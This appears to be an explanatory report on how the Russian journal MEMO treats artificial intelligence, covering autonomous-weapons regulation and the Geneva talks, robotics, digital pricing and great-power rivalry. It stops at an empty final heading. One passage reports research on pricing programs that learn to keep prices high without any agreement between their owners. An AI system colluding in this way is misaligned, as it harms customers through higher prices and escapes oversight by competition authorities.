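# The Russian journal MEMO on artificial intelligence and international security

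## What is the MEMO journal, and who writes in it?

MEMO is the short name of *World Economy and International Relations*, a Russian academic journal of economics and politics published monthly since July 1957. Russian scholars call it МЭ и МО, after its Russian title, Мировая экономика и международные отношения. Its founders are the Russian Academy of Sciences and one of the academy's institutes, the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO) in Moscow, which also publishes it. In its *Publication Information*, IMEMO ranks the journal first among the reviewed periodicals of its field in Russia and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. This ranking is the publisher's own, but the main international databases index the journal, and articles in it count towards a Russian doctorate.

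The journal covers many subjects besides artificial intelligence. The latest issue on IMEMO's site, No. 8 of 2026, leads with global tax reform and the deadlock in Germany's governing coalition. IMEMO intends the journal for researchers and students of international affairs, as well as government officials and analysts at banks and large companies.

Andrei Ryabov, who has a degree in history, is the editor-in-chief of IMEMO's *World Economy and International Relations*. According to the journal's home page, the academy's department for global problems and international relations supervises the journal. The page also has a notice that authors' opinions may differ from those of the editors.

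### The institute behind the journal

IMEMO opened in 1956 as the successor to the Institute of World Economy and World Politics, which had existed from 1925 to 1948. Its researchers studied how market economies and foreign political systems worked, and by the institute's account no other centre in the country matched it. Several specialised institutes later split off from it, including one that studies the United States and Canada. Two of its directors became leading politicians. Alexander Yakovlev helped design Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, and Yevgeny Primakov was Russia's prime minister in 1998 and 1999. The institute took Primakov's name in 2015.

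IMEMO now employs 375 researchers. Five are full members of the academy, including Alexei Arbatov, who has written for the journal about nuclear arms for many years. The institute's work has always had an audience in government as well. In a University of Pennsylvania profile, IMEMO says its mission is to supply a reliable analytical basis for political decisions, and it names federal and regional government bodies among those it works with. A similar profile at On Think Tanks, a website about policy research, also lists expert advice on legislation and government policy, and consulting for the executive branch. The institute also compiles digests of foreign research, and its description of one in IMEMO's *Electronical Resources* refers to the bodies that decide Russia's foreign and security policy.

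The On Think Tanks profile also describes IMEMO as taking an "independent and uncommitted position" in its research. That description needs some care, because IMEMO has been a federal state budgetary institution since 2016, which means the state owns it and pays for much of its work. A state institute can still print disagreement, and the notice on the journal's home page allows for it. But the journal is not a forum outside the state, and this affects how far its articles can represent Russian expert opinion.

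### Who can publish there

Authors do not have to work at IMEMO. The institute's list of eligible authors includes researchers at other Russian think tanks, university teachers from Russia and neighbouring states, postgraduates, bank and industry analysts, company managers, serving officials and foreigners. For example, Sharikov (2024) wrote *International Regulations of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* at the academy's Institute of Europe with a grant from the Russian science ministry.

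The editorial board is similarly mixed. IMEMO's *Editorial Board* lists 36 members. Eleven hold posts at IMEMO, and thirteen come from institutions outside Russia, including Georgetown University in Washington, the University of Warwick and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Others teach or do research in Kazan, Perm, Novosibirsk and Vladivostok. Board members also write for the journal. Anatolii Torkunov, who heads MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, co-wrote a 2023 article on Russia's turn to the East. The list shows who is publicly associated with the journal, but it is weaker evidence of who shapes an issue, because a seat on an academic board can involve a lot of work or almost none.

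The editors currently invite articles on changes in globalization, the formation of a new world order, and "shifts in civilization" during the move to a digital society. They also want review articles on the development of particular regions, such as Latin America or Africa. They don't name AI, but it fits under the digital topic. The journal has no regular section for technology. World Economy and International Relations' *Editorial Policies*, a page on a mirror site, lists 22 sections, most of them for regions, with others for security, economics and political theory. The editors have to place an article on AI in one of these, so a reader who wants to find every such article has to search the whole journal.

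The same page describes a double-blind review process, in which author and referee do not learn each other's names. The editors read each manuscript first and may reject it at once, for instance because it ignores the main literature, repeats what is already well known or reads like journalism. If it passes, an outside specialist in the subject recommends acceptance, rejection or a rewrite. The editors consider the recommendation and then decide. They keep each review for at least five years and send a copy to the education ministry on request.

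Reviewing should take two to eight weeks, but publication takes longer. Sharikov's manuscript arrived on 13 June 2024. He revised it in August, the editors accepted it on 26 September, and it came out in the December issue. The editors warn that manuscripts received after 1 July will most likely have to wait until the following year. A six-month delay does little harm for most of the journal's subjects, but it is a real drawback for AI, so a reader should date an article's facts by when the author finished it. Sharikov last checked his online sources on 23 August 2024, about four months before the date on the cover.

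### What an article there is worth

Publishing in MEMO helps Russian scholars get a research degree. Russia has two: the candidate of sciences, roughly a PhD, and above it the doctor of sciences, which usually takes many more years. Applicants for either must publish their main results in journals on an official list. The Higher Attestation Commission (VAK in Russian), the state body that oversees academic degrees, maintains this list by field. MEMO is on it for three economic specialties (world economy, economic theory, and regional and branch economics) and three political ones (international relations, the history and theory of politics, and political institutions).

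Computer science, law and military science are missing. A doctoral student in machine learning would therefore have little reason to send work to MEMO, while a student of international relations who writes about AI has good reason to do so. This probably strongly influences who writes about AI in the journal, and from what perspective.

Two foreign citation databases also index the journal, Elsevier's Scopus and its main rival, Web of Science. Web of Science lists it in the Emerging Sources Citation Index, a tier below its older and more selective indexes. In Russia, the journal stood at the second level of the "White List", a state ranking of scientific periodicals, according to a mirror of IMEMO's *World Economy and International Relations* that stops in early 2025. Overall, this is a respectable position, well below the top international journals in the field but high enough that a Russian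 economist or political scientist would want to publish there.

### How an outsider can read it

Every recent article has a page on IMEMO's website in English and another in Russian, each with a free abstract and list of references. New issues go to subscribers first, and IMEMO opens the full text on its site three months after publication. The archive is also open back to the mid-1980s. Older descriptions of the journal suggest much more restricted access. The mirror with the reviewing rules still lists prices of $16 for an article and $97 for an issue, with limits on copying for three years. Its front page for IMEMO's *World Economy and International Relations* also lists Nauka as the publisher, while the journal's own site lists IMEMO.

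Language is the harder barrier, because the full texts are in Russian. IMEMO's list of *English translations of selected articles* usually has one to three from each issue, and none of the titles from 2022 to 2025 mentions artificial intelligence. IMEMO translated a study of private consumption in China and another of the conflict in Abkhazia from the issue with Sharikov's article. People who don't read Russian have only the English abstracts for most of what the journal has printed on AI.

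The English abstracts are deliberately fuller than the Russian ones. When the editors of МЭ и МО were preparing the journal to enter Scopus and Web of Science, they rewrote their rules for authors, effective 2014. These databases include an article's abstract and references but not its text, so the editors wanted those parts to convey the main findings to foreigners who cannot read the rest. The Russian abstract may be a single paragraph of up to 600 characters. The English one should be about 250 to 300 words and may be longer, and it cannot be a word-for-word translation of the Russian.

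The Russian and English abstracts of an article can therefore differ a good deal. Sharikov's Russian abstract for *Регулирование смертоносных автономных систем вооружений* has five sentences and does little more than list the American, European and NATO positions he covers. The English one has fourteen sentences, and adds Russia's view of a 2023 United Nations resolution and his own argument about why lethal autonomous weapons are dangerous. Someone who read only the Russian abstracts would think the journal's authors were more neutral than they are. The English abstracts are written for foreigners and are too short to include evidence, so the full text that Russian colleagues read may be more guarded or more blunt.

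### Two terms: strategic stability and LAWS

Much of what the journal prints on weapons relies on the idea of strategic stability, which at its simplest means a state of relations between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first. The journal's standard article on the term is *Strategic Stability before and after Cold War* by Arbatov and Dvorkin (2011), both of IMEMO. They write in the abstract that Moscow and Washington long used the term to mean different things. The two governments first put an agreed definition, in very general form, into a joint statement in June 1990. Arbatov and Dvorkin say this definition replaced an older principle, "equality and equal security", which had been too vague to bind anyone.

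In the statement, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), the two sides agreed to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike by putting fewer warheads on each missile and preferring weapons that could survive an attack. To see why the number of warheads matters, suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a missile in its silo. If that missile carries ten warheads, the attacker uses two to eliminate ten and gains by striking first. If it carries one, the attacker uses two to eliminate one and ends up worse off. Survivable weapons, such as submarines at sea, also reduce the incentive to strike first, because the attacker cannot count on finding them. The statement also ties offensive arms to defensive ones. A missile shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left to a country that had been hit first, which would make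 striking first more attractive.

The two governments listed an "unexpected technological breakthrough" among the possible causes of nuclear war, alongside accident, miscalculation and terrorism, and that concern is still relevant. In 2011, Arbatov and Dvorkin thought new threats would inevitably erode stability and make armies or terrorists more likely to use nuclear weapons.

Some Russian authors define strategic stability more narrowly than others. In a 2010 survey quoted in the Moscow foreign-policy journal Russia in Global Affairs, Arbatov's team kept to the 1990 statement and described a balance between the two powers' strategic forces in which neither has an incentive to strike first. Stefanovich (2021), also writing from IMEMO but in a different journal, described relations in which a large-scale armed conflict between great powers is very unlikely, in *30+ лет стратегической стабильности*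 ("30+ Years of Strategic Stability"). The choice of definition affects which new technologies count as threats to stability. Under the narrow definition, software that helps one side find the other's mobile missile launchers is a threat, but a cheap drone for use against infantry is not. Under the wide definition, the drone may also be a threat if it makes a great power more willing to go to war.

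The other term is lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper published at Stanford University, defines them in much the same words and gives their popular name, "killer robots". States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. PIR Center's *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a Russian account of the talks, describes about three years of informal meetings before the formal sessions of a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets in Geneva.

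Governments still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The Russian Foreign Ministry has objected to a draft UN resolution partly because its sponsors used both "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", which the ministry thought could cause legal uncertainty and set back the GGE's search for a common description. The complaint may be tactical, but the term is hard to define. For decades navies have had guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by themselves. Whether these guns count as LAWS depends on whether the term covers machines that fire only at other machines, and on whether having a sailor ready to switch the gun off counts as human control.

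## What do its authors say about autonomous weapons and AI in war?

The journal's main article on autonomous weapons is Pavel Sharikov's *International Regulations of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, published in December 2024. Sharikov discusses the American approach first, then the European one and the UN talks, and ends with possible ways to regulate the weapons. The English abstract only outlines his argument.

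None of the article's three sections is about Russia. The subtitle, "Transatlantic Security Dialogue", partly explains this, but the gap is still odd in a Russian article on a subject where Russia's vote matters so much. Only one of the 17 academic works it lists is by a Russian, Vadim Kozyulin, and none of the 17 official documents comes from the Russian government.

### American, European and NATO rules

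Sharikov starts with the United States because, he writes, it pioneered the regulation of LAWS in military strategy. He probably has in mind Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many such weapons before the military develops and fields them. The word "appropriate" is so broad that a commander who sends a drone to an area where only enemy tanks are operating, and lets it choose among them, may already have exercised enough judgment.

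Two other American documents on his list go beyond the Defense Department. One is a 2023 bill in Congress to stop an AI system from launching a nuclear weapon on its own. The other is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Washington promoted that year and which is not legally binding.

Europe has no single equivalent of the American directive. Sharikov describes Europe as working through regional bodies, mainly NATO and the European Union. NATO published a summary of its AI strategy in October 2021 and a summary of its autonomy plan a year later. The EU documents he lists are largely civilian, such as a 2018 coordinated plan for AI and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it is of little use for regulating weapons. The EU does take common positions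 in the Geneva expert group, and Sharikov lists one from July 2023.

### The OODA loop

Sharikov also credits American researchers with helping to explain the basics of autonomy in military affairs. His example is John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who described combat as a repeating cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). A pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is and what it will probably do, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out. The manoeuvre changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. Boyd thought the faster side would win. If one pilot completes a cycle while the other is still deciding, the slower pilot acts on outdated information and falls further behind with each cycle.

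When a drone has a human operator, the camera's picture travels by radio to the operator, who recognises a vehicle, perhaps asks a superior for permission, and sends a command back. If this takes ten seconds, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in that time. If software on the drone recognises the truck and steers towards it, the delay might be a fifth of a second, and the truck moves about three metres. The drone can also carry on if the enemy jams its radio link, which may matter more to an army than the time saved.

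Most of the time automation saves comes from the orient and decide steps, where a person might notice that a truck is an ambulance. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, defends the role of humans in command decisions in the digital age. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer warned in a 2017 article, which Sharikov cites, that if both sides automate, their systems could react to each other within seconds and escalate a clash before either government understood it. Of the risks in this literature, this one is most clearly connected to strategic stability, because a government that fears losing control of a crisis within minutes has more reason to strike early.

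### Would cheap weapons upset the military balance?

Sharikov's own concern, according to the abstract, is that LAWS may give their owner a significant strategic advantage and "break the balance of military power". His reasons are that they are "dispensable, and relatively cheap to recover", by which he presumably means cheap to replace, and that they need no additional people to operate them.

The reasoning seems to go as follows. Commanders are careful with crewed aircraft because losing one may mean losing a pilot who took years to train. They can send an uncrewed aircraft on a mission from which it will probably not return and, if the replacement is cheap, do the same the next day. If the aircraft also selects its own targets, they can launch many at once without an operator for each. A state that gets such weapons well before its rivals could therefore attack more often than they could,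 and with more weapons.

Much of Sharikov's argument is a reason to worry about cheap drones in general, which are not the subject of the Geneva talks. A small drone with a human pilot on the ground is just as expendable as an autonomous one, and it may be cheaper because it needs less software. Only the saving in operators is specific to autonomy.

Autonomy also reduces staffing less than it seems to, because it removes the crew or pilot but leaves most of the support staff. In 2016 the US Navy and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched Sea Hunter, a 132-foot ship. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, pointed out that it had no permanent crew, but people ashore still have to fuel such a ship, repair it and plan its missions.

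It is also unclear whether cheap weapons help the strong or the weak. At first sight they help the weak, because a government with $50 million cannot buy a $100 million fighter aircraft but can buy 1,000 drones at $50,000 each. Sharikov cites a 2021 report by UN experts that described drones able to attack without a data link to an operator being used in Libya's civil war, where neither side was a major military power.

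But a richer state can buy the same drones. If the poor government's rival has $500 million, it gets 10,000 of them, and the ratio is ten to one at any price. A lower price changes the balance only if the poorer side could previously afford nothing useful, or if the richer side is slow to switch. Armies seem to be switching. *New Trends in the Procurement and Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, by the IMEMO researcher Yevtodyeva, found that they were buying more small drones, including civilian ones with altered software, and fewer heavy ones. The United States has moved in this direction too. In an August 2023 speech that Sharikov lists, the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years and offset China's advantage in numbers.

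Not needing operators probably matters more than the price. If every drone needs an operator, the number of people an army can recruit and train limits the size of its drone force. If drones need no operators, the limit is how many the country's factories can produce. This favours countries with a lot of industry and few recruits, some of them strong and some weak. So Sharikov is probably right that autonomous weapons could shift the balance, but his abstract gives no reason to expect a shift in any particular direction. Any shift may also be brief, because rivals can copy a cheap weapon quickly.

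### Resolution 78/241 and Russia's position

Sharikov writes that in 2023, before the UN's GGE had finished its recommendations, some states initiated "a resolution banning LAWS" in the First Committee, where the General Assembly discusses disarmament. A number of states, including Russia, considered this premature.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution, 78/241, on 22 December 2023, with 152 states in favour and four against. It called for action on the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, and in paragraph 2 it asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views for a report. It did not ban the weapons, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states anyway. Many of its supporters do want a ban on at least some autonomous weapons. In October 2023 the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new prohibitions.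 Sharikov lists that appeal, so he may have confused the resolution with the appeal. The error may also come from the translation, since his Russian abstract does not mention the resolution.

Sharikov's summary makes his government sound more open to future rules on LAWS than it is. Russia has itself used the word "premature", but more broadly. Its submission to the Secretary-General under paragraph 2 applied the word to any discussions aimed at negotiating "rules of behaviour" for LAWS. "Premature" suggests that rules might be acceptable later, but the rest of the submission offers little support for that. The government sees no convincing reason for immediate restrictions or bans, and no need to adapt international humanitarian law, the body of law on the conduct of war, which it considers already fully applicable to these weapons.

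Russia's proposed definition would also limit the effect of any rules. The submission defines a LAWS as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator. This would exclude many current systems because an operator takes some part in using them. The definition might also exclude drones that explode on their targets, since these could count as ordnance, although the submission does not make this clear. If they do count, the definition would leave out many of the cheap, expendable weapons that worry Sharikov.

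On human control, the Russian government takes a position that is hard to pin down. It calls such control an important constraint and wants an operator, or a higher-level control system, to be able to change a weapon's mode or switch it off. But each state should choose its own methods, and these need not involve direct control. The acceptable methods include:

- limits on the types of targets
- limits on how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates
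- testing in real conditions, and greater reliability

The government rejects the term "meaningful human control", which many other states want in a treaty, arguing that it has no general relation to law and politicises the debate. It also recommends that operators continuously monitor LAWS, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that excludes any operator involvement. Its officials may mean that the operator takes no part in the normal course of a mission but can interrupt it. The government assigns responsibility to the official who sets the mission and orders the weapon's use.

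In the submission, the government also argues at length for the benefits of LAWS, saying they can make fewer mistakes than human operators, whose physical and mental state affects their work, and can reduce the risk of accidental strikes on civilians. American diplomats made a similar case to the GGE in a 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, which Sharikov also cites. Whether the claim is true depends on the weapon and where an army uses it, and the submission includes no test results.

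Russia voted against resolution 78/241 and then against a second draft resolution in November 2024. The delegation said in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that it had also voted against ten paragraphs put to separate votes and abstained on the others. It mainly objected to the venue, accusing the sponsors of trying to open parallel talks in New York and undermine the GGE, where, it argued, all the key states working on the technology already meet. It also opposed "artificial deadlines".

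Sharikov's abstract describes the GGE as a body established by the UN, which obscures this dispute. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set it up, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. In the General Assembly a majority is enough, and Russia has lost there twice. This is probably a large part of why the delegation preferred Geneva, though it did not give this as a reason.

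Sharikov and his government differ somewhat on the weapons themselves. The delegation objected to language that concentrated on "challenges" and "concerns", and wanted the advantages considered too. In his abstract, Sharikov mainly raises the concern that LAWS may upset the military balance. Kozyulin, the only Russian scholar on his reading list, is more pessimistic about regulation. He argued at an April 2026 seminar in Moscow that lethal autonomous systems are impossible to ban, according to PIR Center (2026).

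### The Geneva talks in late 2026

The GGE's mandate lasted until 2026, and Russia had hoped the group would agree on recommendations for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. That conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, counted 128 states parties to the convention, and all of them had to agree.

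The most detailed account, Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarises a report in the Guardian. It says that more than 100 states wanted a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. After an all-night session, the conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the parties will keep talking until 2028.

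Journalists differ on who was responsible for the weaker agreement. Stanciuc and the Guardian name Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States. American opposition would be hard to reconcile with an article that presents the United States as the pioneer of regulation, though a government can regulate its own weapons and still refuse a treaty.

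### Romashkina on technologies for war and peace

The journal published an article by Natalia Romashkina in No. 11 of 2024, one issue before Sharikov's. IMEMO's announcement describes its subject only as "modern technologies for war and peace". A search found no abstract, so it is unclear which technologies she covers, what part AI plays in her account, and what she recommends.

Romashkina heads IMEMO's group on information security. IMEMO's *Article by Natalia Romashkina in the Stimson Center Report* describes her article on how information and communication technologies affect strategic stability, and she is also the lead author of a book on the subject. Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich (2023), in *Information Technologies and International Security*, examine whether the UN could run an arms control regime for information technology. This would be difficult because arms control has traditionally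 relied on counting objects that inspectors or satellites can see, such as missile silos, and copies of a program can't be counted that way. The 2024 article may continue this work and, if so, would be more about cyberattacks than autonomous weapons, but that is a guess from her record.

### Nuclear arms, missile defence and arms control

A search of the journal found no article about AI in nuclear command, missile defence or arms control. The closest is Chekov's *Transformation of U.S. Missile Defense Policy* (2023), on American plans to intercept hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Chekov writes that the hardest part will be joining all the elements in one command, control and communication system. AI could plausibly help with that, since the defenders have very little time to track a manoeuvring missile, but AI appears in neither the abstract nor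 the keywords.

Two later issues covered the same field. The main themes of No. 12 of 2025 included arms control, and those of No. 2 of 2026 included the Golden Dome, Donald Trump's planned missile shield. Neither theme has AI in its title.

IMEMO's researchers write about AI and nuclear stability in publications other than MEMO. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, published in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, Stefanovich (2025) includes AI among the technologies that could make relations between nuclear powers less stable. A reader who relied on MEMO alone would therefore underestimate how much work the institute does on this subject.

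## How do its authors treat AI in the economy and in great-power rivalry?

Outside military topics, the journal's authors write about AI mainly as economists. AI comes up in articles on robots, online prices and interest rates, but is seldom the main subject. A search by title and author found no article in the journal on the contest between the United States and China over AI, on chip export controls, or on the civil regulation of AI.

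### Robots

V. Varnavskii's article on global trends in robotics opened the first issue of 2025, according to IMEMO's *No. 1, 2025 of the "MEMO Journal"* (2025). A search found no abstract, so it is unclear what figures he used, how he ranked Russia or what he recommended. Government figures from about the same time put Russia far behind the leaders.

The usual measure is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 employees. Russia's rose from 19 to 29 in 2024, according to the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, quoted by the state news agency TASS. South Korea had more than 1,100. Alikhanov attributed South Korea's figure largely to the structure of its economy, which is fair, since the country makes a lot of cars and electronics and those industries use the most robots.

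Varnavskii's figures for Russia are probably out of date, because an article in a January 2025 issue could hardly have included the total for 2024. The Russian news site www1.ru's *The rate of replacing workers with robots in Russia* (2025) gave an expected density of 40 robots per 10,000 employees for 2025. Vladimir Putin has ordered that Russia be among the top 25 countries by 2030, and Alikhanov's ministry is aiming for a density of about 145. To get there from 40, the density would have to grow by about 29% a year for five years. It has recently grown faster than that, but from a very low base. Russia would have to add 21 robots per 10,000 employees every year, about twice as many as in 2024 or 2025.

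China has quickly reduced its dependence on foreign robots. A decade ago it imported nearly three quarters of the robots it needed, and it now makes 57% of them at home, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. But Chinese producers had an enormous home market. Factories worldwide installed about 542,000 robots in 2024 and had 4.66 million in use, according to the Innopolis University survey *Исследование рынка промышленной робототехники 2025* ("Industrial Robotics Market Research 2025") by Воробьева, Евсеев and colleagues (2025). Russia has eight main manufacturers, and each would find it hard to reach the volumes that make robots cheap.

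Robot density is also a poor measure of AI use. It counts a welding arm that repeats one movement the same as a machine that uses a camera and a trained model to pick up unfamiliar objects. Russia could reach Putin's target with robots that use no AI.

The journal covered robots in Akimov's *Robotics and Development* (2017), seven years before Varnavskii. Akimov cites a forecast of political instability in African states up to 2050, so he may have been asking what happens to poor countries if robots do the factory work that earlier helped other countries grow rich, though this is a guess from the title and references.

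### Personal prices

*Price Mechanisms of Digital Economy* (Rozanova, 2025) gives the fullest account of AI in business. Rozanova, of the Moscow School of Economics at Lomonosov Moscow State University, reviews recent empirical studies of how digital technology has changed the way companies set prices. The discussion below is based on her abstract and reading list, with some examples added to explain the economics.

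Suppose an online shop wants to charge each customer a different price. Its software records what people looked at, what they bought and what device they used. A model trained on past sales estimates how likely a customer is to buy at each price, and the shop picks the price with the highest expected profit. If an item costs the shop $20, and the model gives a customer a 60% chance of buying at $50 and a 40% chance at $70, the expected profit is $18 at $50 and $20 at $70. The shop therefore shows the customer the $70 price.

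If the model were perfect, the shop would know the most each person would pay and charge exactly that, which economists call first-degree price discrimination. Someone willing to pay $90 would pay $90, and someone willing to pay $30 would pay $30. At a single price of $60, the first customer would have saved $30 and the second would have bought nothing. Personal prices can therefore help poorer customers, but the seller takes all the gain from every sale.

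Rozanova thinks AI could make detailed personalized prices possible, but finds that single prices prevail in practice. She writes in the abstract that this is because complicated price plans still need extra spending on IT and a single price helps companies avoid competing too hard.

Competing shops may earn more if none of them uses personal prices. In a simple example that ignores the cost of the goods, two shops each have 100 loyal customers who pay $10, and one shop could win 20 of the other's customers by charging them $8. If it has to charge everyone the same, it gains $160 from the new customers but loses $200 on the old ones, so it leaves the price alone. With personal prices, it can offer $8 to the 20 and keep charging its own customers $10. The rival can do the same, and soon both have to cut prices to keep the customers they had. Rozanova's reading list includes a 2024 article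 by Foros, Kind and Nguyen-Ones on this mechanism.

If this is right, charging everyone the same price doesn't prove that a company treats its customers well. Personal prices are most worrying when the seller has no serious rivals, and may even help customers when there is serious competition.

The argument about IT costs has probably weakened since the journal accepted the article in December 2024, because AI has made software much cheaper to write. The argument about competition does not depend on software costs, so cheaper AI alone would not make personal prices common.

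Customers' reactions also hold companies back. Rozanova writes that in experiments, people who thought prices were unfair became less loyal and bought less. Her sources include two press reports on whether Uber charged more to frequent users and to people whose phone batteries were low. A company could lose a lot of business from such a story, whether or not it was true.

Companies can also raise what people pay without setting personalized prices. Rozanova describes "obfuscation strategies", in which a seller advertises a low price and adds fees later. AI can help sellers do this by detecting when customers are inattentive.

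Rozanova writes that competition authorities take an interest because several of the new pricing methods could restrict competition. One is the price parity clause. Suppose a booking site takes a 20% commission and forbids hotels to offer rooms for less elsewhere. A new site that takes only 10% cannot attract customers with cheaper rooms, because the hotels may not lower their prices there, so the older site has little reason to cut its commission. She also lists recommendation systems and fees for clicks, referrals and registration.

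Her reading list includes research on whether pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. This problem is harder for the law because competition investigators usually look for an agreement. If two programs each learn that the other matches every price cut, both may stop cutting prices, and there may be no message or meeting for investigators to find.

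Rozanova's abstract contains no advice for Russia, and none of the 38 academic works she lists comes from a Russian journal. She reviews foreign research, so her account is of limited use as evidence about Russian companies.

### Interest rates in a technological revolution

V. Dementiev's *Challenges of the Technological Revolution and Foreign Macroeconomic Experience* (2026) is the main article on technology in that year's No. 3. Dementiev, a corresponding member of the Russian Academy of Sciences who works at its Central Economics and Mathematics Institute, asks what economic conditions a government should create to get industry to adopt new general-purpose technologies quickly. These technologies change many industries at once, as electricity and computing did. His current example is AI.

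He doubts that the standard models of central banking can answer the question. In these New Keynesian models, one equation, the IS curve, links interest rates to output. In simple form it is:

output gap now = expected output gap − a × (real interest rate − natural rate)

The output gap is how far the economy is running above or below its normal capacity. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, and the natural rate is the real rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. *a* measures how strongly people and companies react to changes in the real rate. If *a* is 0.5 and the central bank raises the real rate by two percentage points, output falls by one point.

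Dementiev writes that empirical research casts doubt on whether such models can guide policy. Many of the works he lists test the equation on countries including Britain, Australia and Russia. If *a* is close to zero, or changes from one period to another, a central bank cannot rely on it.

So he compares data on Japan, the United States and China during the previous technological revolution, in microelectronics. He finds that economic indicators that moved in the same direction in one phase could move in opposite directions in another. He concludes that no single monetary policy suits every phase, and that governments should learn only from comparable phases of earlier revolutions.

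The 1990s are a plausible example, though he names no particular case in the abstract. American companies invested heavily in computers and the internet while interest rates were around 5%. Japanese companies invested little, even though rates there were close to zero for much of the decade and low rates normally encourage investment.

Dementiev's advice to Russia is indirect. He adds in his Russian abstract that the state should take these differences into account when it makes policy. The issue was topical in Russia, where the central bank's main rate was 17% when he submitted the article in September 2025. His reading list includes a Bank of Russia note on how its rate decisions affect the economy, but he does not recommend a lower rate in either abstract.

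The argument depends on knowing which phase a country is in, and that is much easier to tell afterwards. The microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but American productivity growth did not pick up noticeably until the mid-1990s. AI is spreading much faster. Its phases may be too short for a government to identify one, find its historical match and adjust policy before the next begins.

AI plays a small part in the article. Dementiev mentions it in the first sentence of the English abstract but not in the Russian one, and it is not among the keywords in either language. His sources include China's 2017 plan for AI, so he probably discusses it somewhere in the text.

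### The contest between the United States and China

In that first sentence, Dementiev writes that countries are competing over the new technologies for "a place in the new world order" and for the extra profits that go to whoever innovates first. This is the clearest statement about AI and great-power rivalry that a search of the journal found. He treats the contest as a reason for good economic policy and says nothing in the abstract about export controls or who is winning.

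World Economy and International Relations comes closest to the subject of chips in a paper on Taiwan by Litvak and Pomozova (No. 2, 2025). They argue, citing a set of US foreign policy documents, that American policy towards the island is neocolonial. They describe Taiwan as a satellite that gives Washington an uninterrupted supply of "strategically important goods", partly in return for privileges and partly under pressure. They do not name the goods in the paper's abstract, but advanced chips are the obvious candidate, since Taiwanese factories make most of the processors that train large AI models. They also hope that the split in Taiwanese society, which they see in the elections of 2022 and 2024, will lead to peaceful reunification with China.

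The colonial comparison fits the chip trade badly. A colony typically sold raw materials to its ruler and bought manufactured goods in return. Taiwan makes some of the most complex products in the world, and American companies cannot quickly replace them, which gives Taiwan some power over Washington. Litvak and Pomozova are more convincing when they say that American policy follows American interests and does not always meet Taiwanese expectations.

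An article in the same issue helps to explain why export controls on electronics can do so much damage. Yurevich, Fedyunina and Simachev measured multinational companies by what they produce abroad instead of by yearly flows of foreign investment, which leave out a factory bought ten years ago even if it is still producing at full capacity. Using OECD data, they confirmed that over the past two decades international production chains grew most in cars and in computers and electronics. When a product crosses many borders, a government that controls one important stage can hold up the rest. This conclusion does not appear in the abstract, which is about better statistics for judging industrial policy.

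Other articles in the journal cover the rivalry but show no sign of discussing AI. IMEMO's announced contents for No. 11 of 2025 include one on the arms race in the Asia-Pacific region and another on American and Chinese efforts to lead in global healthcare. The same issue includes materials from a round table on how economic and technological change affects "various processes in the modern world". AI may well have come up there, given the topic, but IMEMO's notice lists no speakers or arguments, and a search found no abstract.

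Technological sovereignty, a country's ability to make or reliably obtain the technology it needs without depending on unfriendly states, is a common aim in Russian policy. The journal's recent articles approach it mainly through finance and trade. IMEMO's list for No. 3 of 2026 includes articles on cross-border payment systems, investment under sanctions, and Russia's resource policy during Donald Trump's tariff wars. Balatsky and Ekimova (2026), who both work at IMEMO, link robots to sovereignty in a paper for another journal, *Robotisation of the National Economy*. They discuss robotisation in the context of sanctions and technological competition, and how Russia could move from receiving innovations to supplying them.

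Outside MEMO, Russian scholars have also written directly about the AI contest between the United States and China. *United States Approaches to Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness* (2025), by Sudakova of the academy's institute for American and Canadian studies, calls scientific and technological competition the basis of the wider rivalry between the two countries. Its abstract puts China ahead of the United States on a number of AI indicators. That depends heavily on the indicators, because American companies still had the strongest models in late 2026.

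### Civil regulation

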